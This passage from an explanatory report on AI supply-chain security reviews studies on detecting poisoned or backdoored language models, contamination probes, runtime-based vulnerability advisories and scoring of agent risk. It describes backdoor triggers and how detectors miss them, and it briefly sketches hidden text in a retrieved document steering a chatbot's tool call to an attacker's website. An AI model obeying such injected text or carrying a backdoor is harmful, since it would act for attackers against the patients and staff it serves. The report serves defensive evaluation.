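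None of these measures helps if the model was already compromised when its publisher signed it. If an attacker had poisoned the training data of Alder Labs' alder-base 2.0, every customer's hash would still match, every signature would verify, and repeating the quantisation would reproduce the backdoor. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a signature as the publisher's claim that this is the version it meant to release, and they advise treating an outside publisher as untrusted. To check for poisoning, a defender has to examine the model's behaviour or weights.

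### Probes for contamination

Contamination here means that particular texts were in a model's training data. If researchers discover that a public dataset is poisoned, the hospital will want to know whether code-tagger, whose history is unknown, was trained on it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, and the main AIRS probe uses this tendency. It gives the model part of a text, records the probability the model assigns to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), and treats a high probability as a sign that the text was in the training data.

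Nathanson and colleagues report two measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen contaminated text higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at 5% false positives is the share of contaminated texts the probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean texts. Guessing would flag about 5% of contaminated texts.

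| Run | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, for comparison | 0.5 | 5% |
| Control | 0.512 | 26.7% |
| Contaminated | 0.646 | 50.0% |

The control run shows that these figures are weak evidence. Its AUC is at chance level, as it should be, but its detection rate is more than five times what guessing would give. The small sample explains this result. The reported sample size is 30, and 5% of 30 clean texts is 1.5, so one unusual text can move the threshold a long way.

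Even if the 50% rate were exact, the probe would be suitable only for a first screening. If 10 of 1,000 texts were contaminated, it would catch about five of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

The paper's appendix describes a test on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers publish its training data. The test treated two datasets as seen in training and two as unseen, and the probabilities for the two groups overlapped heavily. It also sampled several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness switched on, and measured how much they differed from the model's default answer. Answers to contaminated prompts varied less, which suggests memorisation, but the paper presents this small trial as illustrative only.

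Later work suggests that a bigger sample wouldn't have made the method reliable. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such probes on the OLMo 2 models, with seen and unseen texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best probes averaged an AUC of 0.68. When the two groups of texts differed in kind, scores for the probes that need no labelled examples shifted by as much as 0.42. The appendix test has this weakness because its seen and unseen texts came from different datasets, so a gap between them could reflect style as easily as memory.

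Probes that use only a model's answers do even worse. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, found an AUC of about 0.5 for every method they tried on several models. The hospital has no reliable contamination test for a model that runs at a supplier and returns only text.

### Probes for backdoors

AIRS also has a field for a trigger sweep, in which a program feeds the model many possible triggers and records how often the model's behaviour changes. The paper's abstract mentions running backdoor probes, but the paper gives no results for them. Trigger sweeps are difficult because any phrase, or even a topic, could be a trigger.

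Newer scanners try to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduced research on one for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. This is far better evidence than AIRS has for its own probes, although the scanner missed five of the backdoored models.

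Good detection results on one set of backdoors may not carry over to others. APL supplied one of the test teams for TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors with a perfect AUC of 1 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, which can still serve an attacker who is able to send them repeatedly. In the worst case, performance dropped to roughly random guessing.

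The TrojAI teams also found that clean models can pick up accidental weaknesses that look like planted backdoors, which leads to false alarms. Even when a detector correctly finds a backdoor, nobody can yet be certain of removing it completely, so replacing the model would be safer for a hospital than repairing it.

Defenders may be able to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small models. But an attacker who prepares for the scan can defeat it, so a clean result is weak evidence that a careful attacker has not planted a backdoor.

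### Narrow scope and no overall score

Nathanson and colleagues say their probes are for triage and for spotting changes between versions, not for deciding whether to accept or reject a model. They ran the automated workflow on a single model and haven't shown that it can track changes over months of real use. AIRS also covers only text models, and only the model itself, not the tools it can call, the documents it retrieves or the permissions of an agent built on it. A scan of clinic-chat wouldn't detect a poisoned hospital document that the chatbot reads later.

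AIRS produces no calibrated risk score either. The AIRS paper argues that a single number would mislead because the same finding matters more in some settings than in others. Suppose model A has valid signatures but repeats personal data from its training set, while model B is unsigned and leaks nothing. A company that downloads models from strangers and uses them on public text might reasonably prefer A. A hospital that trained both models on patient notes and stores them on its own servers would prefer B. A fixed formula would rank the two models the same way for both organisations.

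The probe figures suggest another reason for caution. A hash comparison is practically certain, while the contamination probe is barely better than guessing, so averaging the two would hide the difference.

Nathanson and colleagues propose profiles instead of a single score, each with its own weights for a particular task and environment. The weights would be open to inspection, and users could test how much the ranking changes when they adjust them. They leave the design and calibration of these profiles to future work.

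## Scoring flaws by whether they can be exploited in a running AI system

Matching an inventory against the CVE list shows which flawed components a product contains, but not whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the flaws matched to a product's components can't be exploited in that product. The estimate is a practitioner's rough guess from a 2022 blog post. But after a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j became public in late 2021, many security teams did spend days checking systems on which nobody could have exploited it.

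VEX statements are meant to spare customers that work, but a supplier writes them about the product in general and usually knows nothing about a customer's firewall or which features the customer has switched on. These differences can make the same library dangerous in one hospital and harmless in another.

Radanliev and three co-authors therefore want software to write the VEX statement at the customer's site, using evidence from the running system. They designed their framework for agentic AI, in which a model calls tools and takes several steps on its own. They call the resulting statement an execution-bound advisory. It gives a verdict on one flaw and is tied to a recorded run of one system.

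### From a recorded environment to a signed advisory

The framework works in six steps:

1. Before the system starts, the framework records the exact container images, the configuration, and the network and access rules in force. It signs this record, which the authors call an execution envelope.
2. It ties the inventory to the envelope. The SBOM part lists ordinary packages, and the AIBOM part adds model files, prompt templates, tool addresses and search indexes, each with a hash or version identifier.
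3. The system runs with a small monitoring program beside it. The monitor logs which libraries load, which outside connections the system opens, which tools the model calls and what privileges the programs hold. It signs every entry.
4. The framework looks up each component in two public vulnerability databases, OSV and GitHub's, and adds the EPSS score of every flaw it finds and whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue.
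5. A fixed rule combines the inventory, the logs and the access rules into a verdict on each flaw.
6. The framework writes the verdicts as VEX statements in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard machine-readable format for security advisories, and signs them. It then rebuilds the system from the envelope, runs it again, and publishes the advisory only if the second run gives the same verdicts.

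Each verdict comes with a reason built from a template, for example that a rule against outgoing traffic was in force and the monitor detected no outgoing connection. The system uses templates instead of a language model so that an auditor gets the same wording every time.

### The rule and its terms

The paper gives the rule in words and as a flow diagram. Written as a formula for a known vulnerability *v* in one recorded run, it is:

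*Affected(v) = Presence(v) AND Activation(v) AND Feasibility(v)*

| Term | True when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The system contains a component version that has the flaw | SBOM and AIBOM entries, matched against the databases |
| Activation | The system used the vulnerable component during the recorded run | The monitor's logs |
| Feasibility | The environment leaves the attack possible | Network, privilege and isolation rules in the envelope |
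| Affected | All three are true | |

Each term is true or false, so one false term makes the verdict "Not Affected", however severe the flaw is. A component that already has the patch gets a third verdict, "Fixed".

EPSS and KEV are used only after the formula is applied, to decide the order of work. A flaw has high priority if the component was active and the flaw either is in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 0.5. It has low priority if the component was inactive or its EPSS score is below 0.2.

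These two definitions leave a gap and also overlap. An active flaw outside KEV with a score of 0.3 belongs to neither group, and an active flaw in KEV with a score of 0.1 belongs to both. A person would easily resolve these cases, but software that acts alone needs an explicit rule. A KEV listing should probably take priority, since it records actual attacks.

### One flaw at three clinics

Suppose the contractor gives the doctors' chatbot a new tool that looks up drug interactions on an outside website. The tool uses an invented library, fetchkit 3.1, with a flaw that lets a malicious website run commands on any machine that contacts it. The flaw has an EPSS score of 0.62 and isn't in KEV. Three clinics run the same chatbot.

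| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network rule | Blocks outgoing connections | Allows them | Allows them |
| Tool during the recorded run | Doctors tried it | Doctors used it | Nobody used it |
| Presence | True | True | True |
| Activation | True | True | False |
| Feasibility | False | True | True |
| Static matching | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Full method | Not Affected | Affected | Not Affected |

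Static matching sends all three clinics the same warning. Under the full method, only clinic B has to act, with high priority because its score is above 0.5.

Clinics A and C get the same verdict on very different evidence. At clinic A, the network rule will also block the next attempt, as long as it stays in place. At clinic C, nothing prevents the library from running, and a doctor's question could start it tomorrow. An attacker might not need to wait for the doctor, because text hidden in a document that the chatbot retrieves might cause the model to call the tool and direct it to a website the attacker chooses.

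Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss attack paths that nothing triggered during the run. The replay in step six doesn't help, because it repeats the same inputs under the same rules, so a tool that was idle the first time stays idle. Attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never try, and a recording of ordinary use won't include them.

A hospital could reasonably let software close clinic A's case, as long as any change to the network rule reopens it. The signed envelope makes this practical because it records which rule the verdict depended on. Clinic C's case should stay open at a lower priority.

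### What the evaluation reported

The framework's evaluation used about 10,000 component entries. About 62% came from real container images and public SBOM collections, and the rest came from generated dependency graphs. The AI workloads were built for the experiment and ranged from 50 to 5,000 components. Matching produced 6,120 labelled cases involving 3,842 different CVEs, and 41% of the cases were labelled Affected.

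Precision is the share of flagged cases that are labeled Affected, recall is the share of Affected cases that a method flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Measure | Static matching | Full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Reported F1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Two common shortcuts scored lower than static matching. Flagging every flaw with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gave an F1 of 0.74, and ranking by EPSS alone gave 0.69. This is unsurprising, since neither CVSS nor EPSS reflects the system under test.

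The framework's precision and recall give an F1 of 2 × 0.96 × 0.92 / (0.96 + 0.92), or about 0.94. The reported 0.93 may be an average over the five rounds of testing, and the difference does not matter.

The reported reductions in false positives, 37% for medium workloads and 42% for large ones, are harder to reconcile with the stated rates. At those rates, if 1,000 flaws were exploitable, static matching would find 880 of them and raise about 359 false alarms. The full framework would find 920 and raise about 38 false alarms, which is 89% fewer. A 42% reduction would leave about 208 false alarms and a precision near 0.82.

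The static baseline's precision of 0.71 is also puzzling. If the baseline flagged every match, as the description suggests, its precision would be close to 0.41, because 41% of the cases in the set are Affected. It must have discarded many matches by a rule the paper doesn't describe.

To see which parts of the framework helped, the researchers added them one at a time.

| Configuration | Reported gain in precision | Running total |
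|---|---|---|
| Static SBOM matching | | 0.71 |
| With AIBOM entries | About 9 points | About 0.80 |
| With runtime telemetry | 12 to 15 points | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| With access rules, KEV and EPSS | 6 to 8 points | 0.98 to 1.03 |

The total exceeds the reported 0.96, and precision can't exceed 1, so these gains can't all be exact. Their order is still plausible. Telemetry contributed most, and according to the paper, KEV and EPSS mainly changed priorities rather than verdicts.

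About 22% of the components were of kinds that only an AIBOM lists, such as models, prompts and tool connectors. The abstract reports that the framework changed the outcome in 31% of AI-specific cases. Typical reasons were that no prompt led to the flawed library, that a network rule isolated the tool, or that a model-serving library had no open address to receive requests. Elsewhere the paper says that static matching treated all the AI-specific flaws as actionable and that telemetry cleared 54% of them, which implies that 54% of the verdicts changed, not 31%. Either figure would justify including AI components in the inventory, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

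The monitor added only 8.4% to processing on average, and a workload of 5,000 components took about 14 minutes on a fast cloud machine. The verdicts were identical in all 100 replays.

### Where the correct answers came from

No public dataset records which flaws attackers can exploit in running AI systems, so Radanliev and colleagues made their own labels by applying the rule. They labeled a component Affected if it matched a CVE and the logs showed that the conditions for an attack were met, and Not Affected otherwise. The precision of 0.96 was measured against these labels, so it doesn't show how often the framework was right about real attacks.

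They then trained two standard machine-learning classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, on the inventory and the logs, and scored them against the labels. The scores show how well a classifier can reproduce the rule when it has the same kind of data the rule used. Static matching had no access to the logs, so it was bound to score lower. If the rule is wrong about clinic C, the label is wrong too, and a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

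It is unclear which system produced the headline scores, because an earlier part of the paper reports identical precision, recall and F1 for language models that the team refined on 2,000 SBOM entries.

A panel of 12 specialists, the nearest thing to an outside check, reviewed 250 advisories. They agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In 86% of sampled cases, reviewers found the high-priority items more actionable than the low-priority ones. This supports the priority tiers, which put 18% of matched flaws in the top group. However, the paper doesn't report how often the panel agreed with the Affected and Not Affected verdicts. Some of the specialists also came from Oxford and Cisco, where two of the authors work.

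The paper is fairly open about these limits. It presents the results as evidence of feasibility and internal consistency, and calls for trials in production and independent datasets. A more convincing experiment would use flaws with working exploits to attack a running copy of each system, then compare the outcomes with the verdicts.

In practice, the framework's precision would also depend on the share of matches that are exploitable. If that share were only 5%, as the 95% estimate implies, the framework's error rates would produce about 46 correct alarms and 25 false ones for every 1,000 matches, and precision would drop from 0.96 to about 0.65. At the same error rates, most alarms would be false for something much rarer, such as a malicious model file.

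Missing evidence is a more serious problem. In one test, the researchers randomly deleted 10% to 30% of the log entries, and the rule then leaned towards Not Affected. This is unsafe for a defender, because flaws would disappear from the list of things to fix if a monitor crashed or an intruder switched it off. The researchers, however, describe the result as conservative and "a reliable safety floor".

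The framework also covers only known software flaws. It leaves out poisoned training data unless it takes the form of something that executes in the deployed system. The backdoor in Alder Labs' alder-base 2.0 has no CVE, so there is no *v* for the formula to evaluate.

### Related frameworks and what their authors tested

Radanliev and overlapping teams published two other papers in 2026. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the runtime method, from March. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the underlying inventory. AIVEX, a proposal by the independent researcher Devashri Datta, deals with the harm that an exploited flaw could do. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat*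 introduced it in June 2026.

| Work | Question it is meant to settle | Tested on | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation* | Can an attacker exploit this flaw in this system? | About 10,000 component entries | Agreement with the framework's own rule, and repeatability |
| *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* | The same, with four possible verdicts | Three data-analysis workloads | Whether a rerun gave the same outputs, environment and verdicts |
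| *Operationalising AIBOMs* | Which known flaws match the listed components? | 17 workflows with 6,520 components | Accuracy of matching, and whether other sites could rebuild the system |
| AIVEX | How much harm would exploitation do here? | No test reported | |

The March version handles uncertainty better than its successor. Its four verdicts are "Not Affected", "Affected: Mitigated", "Affected: Requires Review" and "Under Investigation". The last applies when the logs are inconclusive or contradict each other. If one of its monitoring programs stops without warning, the system holds back its results and records an incident. Clinic A would get "Affected: Mitigated", so the reader would know that the flaw is live and that only a network rule protects against it. But Clinic C would still get "Not Affected", because this version also clears components that the system didn't use.

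Its evaluation mainly tested repeatability. The team ran three jobs (anonymising data, processing tables and training simple models) and then repeated them. The verdicts matched every time, and 96.4% of the output files were identical byte for byte, compared with 72.1% for ReproZip, an existing tool that packages experiments so that others can rerun them. ReproZip and the other two comparison tools don't issue verdicts on flaws, so the experiment could not compare verdicts across tools. Repeatability also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a system can repeat a wrong one. The March system only shows its verdicts to human reviewers, with automatic blocking left to future work.

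*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* also reports a case in which a scanner found a flaw in the machine-learning library PyTorch when it examined a project's folder, but not when it read the same project's SBOM. The folder scan had covered a Python environment that the SBOM scan didn't reflect. In the formula, an omission like that makes Presence false, so the verdict is "Not Affected" before anyone looks at the logs.

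*Operationalising AIBOMs* gives some idea of how often Presence is wrong. The paper extends the CycloneDX format with fields for the model's hash, training data, running conditions and outputs, and each finished inventory is signed. The extended format was used in secure environments for analysing sensitive data such as health records. In 17 workflows, the paper's software matched 181 different vulnerabilities to the components with a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 91.4%, which means it missed about one known flaw in twelve.

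Most of the misses came from libraries that no package file declared and from unclear version numbers in older containers. The system marks components it can't resolve as unverifiable instead of silently dropping them, so a security team can follow up. It reduced the time an analyst needed for each validation from 110 minutes to 41. It also proposed 21 fixes, such as patching a container or freezing a library at one version. But the accuracy figures cover only the matching of flaws to components and don't measure exploitability. They measure something different from the later paper's 0.96 and 0.92, although the values are very similar.

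AIVEX fills a gap that all three papers leave open. SecurityWeek gives the example of two flaws, one rated 9.8 on CVSS in an office analytics dashboard and one rated 5.2 in the software that combines sensor readings for a delivery robot in a public warehouse. Most teams would fix the dashboard flaw first, even though the robot flaw could injure somebody. The tiers in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation* don't solve this, because they contain no term for harm. If the robot flaw had an EPSS score below 0.2 and wasn't in KEV, it would get low priority even if the vulnerable code ran all day.

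Datta's proposal has two parts. In the first, the safety relevance interpretation layer (SRIL), people annotate each flaw with four kinds of context:

- whether the component has a safety-critical function
- which stage of the AI system's life the flaw affects, such as training or use
- how severe the real consequences of exploitation would be
- how the particular deployment changes the chance of exploitation

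AIVEX, the second part, puts these annotations into extra fields in CycloneDX's VEX format so software can turn them into decisions such as "remediate now", "monitor" or "defer". The hospital could then prioritize a modest flaw in the part of the chatbot that reads drug doses over a severe one in the billing service.

The weak point is the manual work. The Johns Hopkins team found hand-completed forms unsustainable for large numbers of models, and SRIL requires someone to judge every flaw and revise that judgement whenever the deployment changes. One workable combination would use runtime evidence to shorten the list first, then have people judge the consequences of only the remaining flaws, as long as flaws like clinic C's stay on the list.

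In *Moving Beyond Severity Scores* (2026), an article for the professional association ISACA, Datta writes that many organisations struggle to turn SBOM and VEX documents into clear risk decisions. Others may be interested in the proposal. Datta told SecurityWeek that the software company Flexera was about to ship SRIL to customers, that the security company Anchore was working on it, and that the CycloneDX working group was considering AIVEX. These are Datta's own claims, and they don't show that teams using the annotations fix dangerous flaws any sooner.

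## Scoring the risk of whole AI agents and systems

A security team that runs dozens of AI systems needs more than a list of exploitable flaws to decide which system to examine first. A chatbot with no known flaws can still do great harm if it is allowed to change patient records without asking anyone. Several recent frameworks therefore score a whole agent, project or class of weakness. Most combine grades by a fixed rule, while one updates its estimate as the system's behaviour changes.

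### What an agent is allowed to do

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory of an agent's powers. The inventory refers to the SBOM and AIBOM for packages and models, and adds the agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. A scorer then uses six inputs to turn the inventory into a score out of 100.

| Input | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent does more without a person |
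| Tool risk | Its most dangerous tool can do more damage |
| Data sensitivity | It can read more confidential data |
| External exposure | It has more contact with outside systems |
| Memory persistence | It keeps information for longer |
| Governance weakness | Risky tools need no approval, logs or an emergency stop are missing, prompts change without control, or credentials are too broad |

The paper doesn't give the formula or the weights, so the example below uses an invented rule. Each input gets a grade from 0 to 5, and the score is the sum of the grades as a percentage of the maximum. In the example, the doctors' chatbot gains a tool that can change prescriptions.

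| Input | Before | After, no approval step | After, with approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool risk | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Data sensitivity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| External exposure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory persistence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Governance weakness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Score with equal weights | 43 | 60 | 53 |
| Score with double weight on tool risk and governance | 40 | 65 | 55 |

The score rises by 17 points under one set of weights and 25 under the other. If the tool runs at an outside service, the chatbot's SBOM might not change, which is the best reason to keep a separate record of what an agent is allowed to do.

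Dutta and Moharir tested their scorer on 13 open-source agents that write code, search documents or work in teams. The mean score was 53.5. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, because it acts with little supervision, has tools in the riskiest tier and can read internal data. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, and Dutta and Moharir would review those seven first. But only one agent's total score fell in the "High" band, so a team that reviewed only that band would miss most of the seven.

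Dutta and Moharir also built a second scorer with different weights. The two scorers ranked the agents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", to only six of the 13 agents (46%). The authors conclude that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels and that the score is suitable for triage and for noticing changes.

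To test how well the format reveals changes, the researchers made 33 alterations to the files, such as adding a tool or switching off logging. Their software found and correctly classified all 33. This was an easy test, since the software compares two structured files and every alteration was to a field in those files. It wouldn't detect a tool that nobody had declared in them.

Another headline result, on risk coverage, has a similar weakness. The format exposed 100% of the applicable risk categories, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM and 20.9% for an AIBOM, but the authors chose the categories and designed the format to cover them. The agents' poor record-keeping is a more useful finding for incident responders. On a 100-point scale of how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, coding agents averaged 34.6 and document-search agents 21.0.

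### From graded controls to one total

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) publishes its scoring rules in full. It defines 62 security controls and grades each from 0 to 3.

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance | Untracked | Stated | Documented | Cryptographically signed |
| SBOM | Absent | Manual | Automated | Automated and signed |
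| Library versions | Floating | Partly fixed | Fixed, not verified | Fixed and verified |

The grades become a total in four steps:

1. An assessor looks at specified files and grades each control.
2. The software works out the strength of each mitigation, a defence that MITRE ATLAS lists against an attack technique. Mandatory controls count at their weakest grade and interchangeable ones at their strongest. The mitigation gets the lower of these two results.
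3. The software rates how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. A technique gets 3 if any core mitigation is absent. It gets 0 only if every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one is at least at 2.
4. It multiplies each feasibility by an impact grade from 0 to 3 and adds up the products.

Suppose the hospital's core mitigation against a tampered model has two mandatory controls, provenance (graded 1) and published hashes (graded 3), plus a choice between an SBOM (graded 2) and vulnerability scanning (graded 0). The mandatory controls are worth 1 together and the choice is worth 2, so the mitigation gets 1. If the other mitigations are strong, the attack has a feasibility of 2. With an impact of 2, it adds 4 points to the total.

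Signing the model raises the provenance score to 3. The SBOM is now the weakest part, so the mitigation scores 2 and the attack adds 2 points. Signing the SBOM as well reduces the attack's contribution to zero.

The published evaluation assessed five open-source projects on the 15 controls that an outsider can check in a public code repository. Model provenance was not one of them. The evaluation covered 54 attack techniques and set every impact at 2, so the worst possible total was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each project raised the same set of up to eight controls to grade 3.

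| Project | Total before | Total after | Techniques still at maximum feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 38 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 43 |

They also added automatic SBOM generation and code scanning to copies of KServe and of vLLM, another program for running models. In each copy, one technique out of 54 dropped by one level, taking 2 points off the total. Automatic SBOMs are worth having, but by this measure they do little on their own to make attacks harder.

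The totals partly measure documentation, because much of the evidence comes from readme files and security policies, and a control with no visible evidence gets 0. A company that limits access through its own network equipment would get no points for that control. The Cassava project, a small demonstration that classifies plant leaves, has the worst possible total because it has almost none of these documents.

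Huang and colleagues also formally verified the rules. They broke four properties down into 302 checks, and a solver searched all the permitted grades for a counterexample to each check and found none. The checks establish that every combination of grades produces a result, that results stay on the scale, that the software applies its rules in the declared order, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. The last property matters because signing its models shouldn't raise a team's risk score.

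The proofs don't show whether the grades are right, whether ATLAS lists the right defences, or whether attackers succeed less often against projects with low totals. Even a scorer that gave every project the maximum would pass all four tests.

The grades are the least certain part of the scoring. Two assessors graded 15 controls on two projects and agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 grades. Eleven of the other 12 differed by one level, and the authors think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. That may be too optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, and a 0 for a core mitigation automatically gives an attack the maximum feasibility rating.

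### How much the setting decides

Neither of these methods estimates how often an attack happens. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) try to estimate this from past incidents. They sort reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, into 29 groups of weaknesses, one of which covers supply chain attacks and malicious pretrained models. Each group gets a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups, and an impact *I* on the same scale.

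A curve turns likelihood and impact into a severity *U* between 0 and 1. The score then adds five modifiers, also between 0 and 1:

*U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)*

*Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R*

*C* stands for the sensitivity of the setting, *G* for the level of regulation and oversight, *T* for technical exposure, *E* for public reach, and *R* for the risk that remains after safeguards.

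The supply chain group has 15 recorded incidents, a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5. Likelihood times impact is 10, so *U* is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 0.699, and contributes 0.245 to the score. For a general-purpose public chatbot, the authors set the modifiers at 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, which add another 0.4375. The total score is 0.682, in the "Moderate" band.

Almost two-thirds of that score comes from the modifiers, which would be the same for any weakness in that chatbot. The paper also lists default modifiers for other kinds of system. The scores are very different when those are used in the formula and the supply chain group's likelihood and impact stay the same.

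| Setting | Contribution of modifiers | Supply chain score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 0.358 | 0.602 | Moderate |
| General-purpose chatbot | 0.438 | 0.682 | Moderate |
| Diagnostic assistant in healthcare | 0.563 | 0.807 | High |
| Facial recognition in public places | 0.595 | 0.840 | High |

Moving from the chatbot to the diagnostic assistant adds 0.125 to the score, while doubling the likelihood from 2 to 4 in the chatbot would add only 0.074. It makes sense for a malicious model to count for more in a hospital, but adding the setting to the score, instead of multiplying by it, has odd results. A weakness with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.563, or "Moderate", in the diagnostic assistant. In the general-purpose chatbot, no weakness can score above 0.770, so none can reach the "Critical" band, which starts at 0.85.

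CORTEX would also fail the kind of check that Huang and colleagues ran. Its governance modifier rises when an organisation moves from documented processes to externally audited ones, so being audited makes the organisation's risk score worse.

Muhammad and colleagues' description of residual risk is inconsistent with their formula. They report that lowering *R* from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03 in many simulation runs, but under the formula the score should fall by 0.0075.

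The incident data are also thin. The authors write that they assigned more than 1,200 incidents to the 29 groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624. They acknowledge that incidents are underreported in such databases. This probably affects supply chain attacks more than most other groups, since a company that quietly removes a malicious model has little reason to tell the public.

### Updating an estimate while the system runs

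*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that updates its risk estimate after every exchange between an AI system and its surroundings, whereas scores based on documents change only when somebody reassesses the system. The monitor treats the system as a black box and assumes that risk comes from three hidden sources: the datasets, the hardware and the model.

The method rests on Bayesian updating, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot's documents are corrupt, and a certain kind of odd answer is four times as likely if they are. One such answer raises the estimate to 31%, and a second, independent one raises it to 64%. CENTRY does something similar with a continuous probability distribution for each source, and a trained model judges what each exchange implies. The cycle has four stages:

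- **Predict.** The monitor forecasts the next exchange.
- **Surprise.** It measures how improbable the actual exchange was under that forecast.
- **Explain.** It updates the distributions for the three sources, converts each into a rating from 0 to 1, and can then restrict a dataset, cut computing power or replace the model.
- **Learn.** It adjusts its own forecasts and its rules for acting.

Banerjee and Raju give a worked example in which all the probabilities are assumed, and don't report an experiment on a running system. In the example, a clinician asks an assistant about taking two medicines together, and it answers confidently, without a source, that no special review is needed. The monitor had given such an answer only a 4% chance, so the surprise is −ln(0.04), or 3.22, which is above the alarm level of 2.5.

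| Source | Assumed mean and standard deviation | Rating | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.3 |
| Hardware | −0.57, 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Model | −0.45, 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.2 |

In this example, the rating is the probability that the hidden risk value is above zero, so 0.977 doesn't mean a 97.7% chance of harm. The rating also combines the size of the estimated risk with the monitor's confidence. A source with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would get the same 0.977, although its estimated risk is a fifth as large. The paper acknowledges that each application needs its own calibrated way of turning distributions into ratings.

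They also prove many theorems about how quickly the monitor detects and contains a problem. Like the 302 checks, these show what follows from certain assumptions. For example, if a successful intervention cuts the expected risk by at least 0.2 and a failed one lets it grow by up to 0.1, then total risk falls on average as long as interventions work more than a third of the time. Only trials on a real system could show how often interventions work.

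Banerjee and Raju propose trials in which researchers would deliberately degrade the data, restrict the hardware or swap in a weaker model, then check whether the corresponding rating changes. This would test the most doubtful part of the method, which is tracing a bad answer to its source, because a corrupt document and a poisoned model can produce the same bad answer. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the source, and want to train the monitor on a database of past cases with known causes, which someone would first have to build.

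Even a well-trained monitor would have trouble detecting the backdoor in Alder Labs' alder-base 2.0, because nothing in the model's exchanges would change its risk estimate until an attacker used the trigger.

### How much the numbers can support

Judgement enters all four methods, mostly through the weights. Dutta and Moharir check theirs with a second scorer, whose results support the order of their agents much better than the labels. Huang and colleagues record every choice in a signed, versioned policy, so an auditor can at least see who changed what. They also tried two alternative policies. When any control could compensate for any other, scores still improved in all five projects. When every control was mandatory, every project scored 324 both before and after the upgrade, so the total could not show improvement.

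Muhammad and colleagues let each organisation choose its own weights, which makes scores from two organisations hard to compare. When they varied the inputs slightly in simulations, the scores had standard deviations of only 0.011 to 0.015. But the simulations kept the weights fixed and stayed within one setting, so they leave out the largest source of variation. CENTRY learns from observed behaviour instead, though people must still choose its starting assumptions and its limits.

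A more technical objection is that multiplying and adding grades assumes equal steps between them. A control at grade 2 is better than one at grade 1, but nothing shows that it is twice as good. If feasibility were scored 0, 1, 4 and 9 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the order would stay the same, but KServe's improvement would shrink from 7% to 3%. Taking the weakest or strongest grade is legitimate because it needs only the order.

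Huang and colleagues accept this and call their total a heuristic. They rely more on the number of techniques at each level, and those counts support the ranking of the five projects. For every level, each project in the table has at least as many techniques at or above that level as the project before it, so the ranking holds however the levels are spaced.

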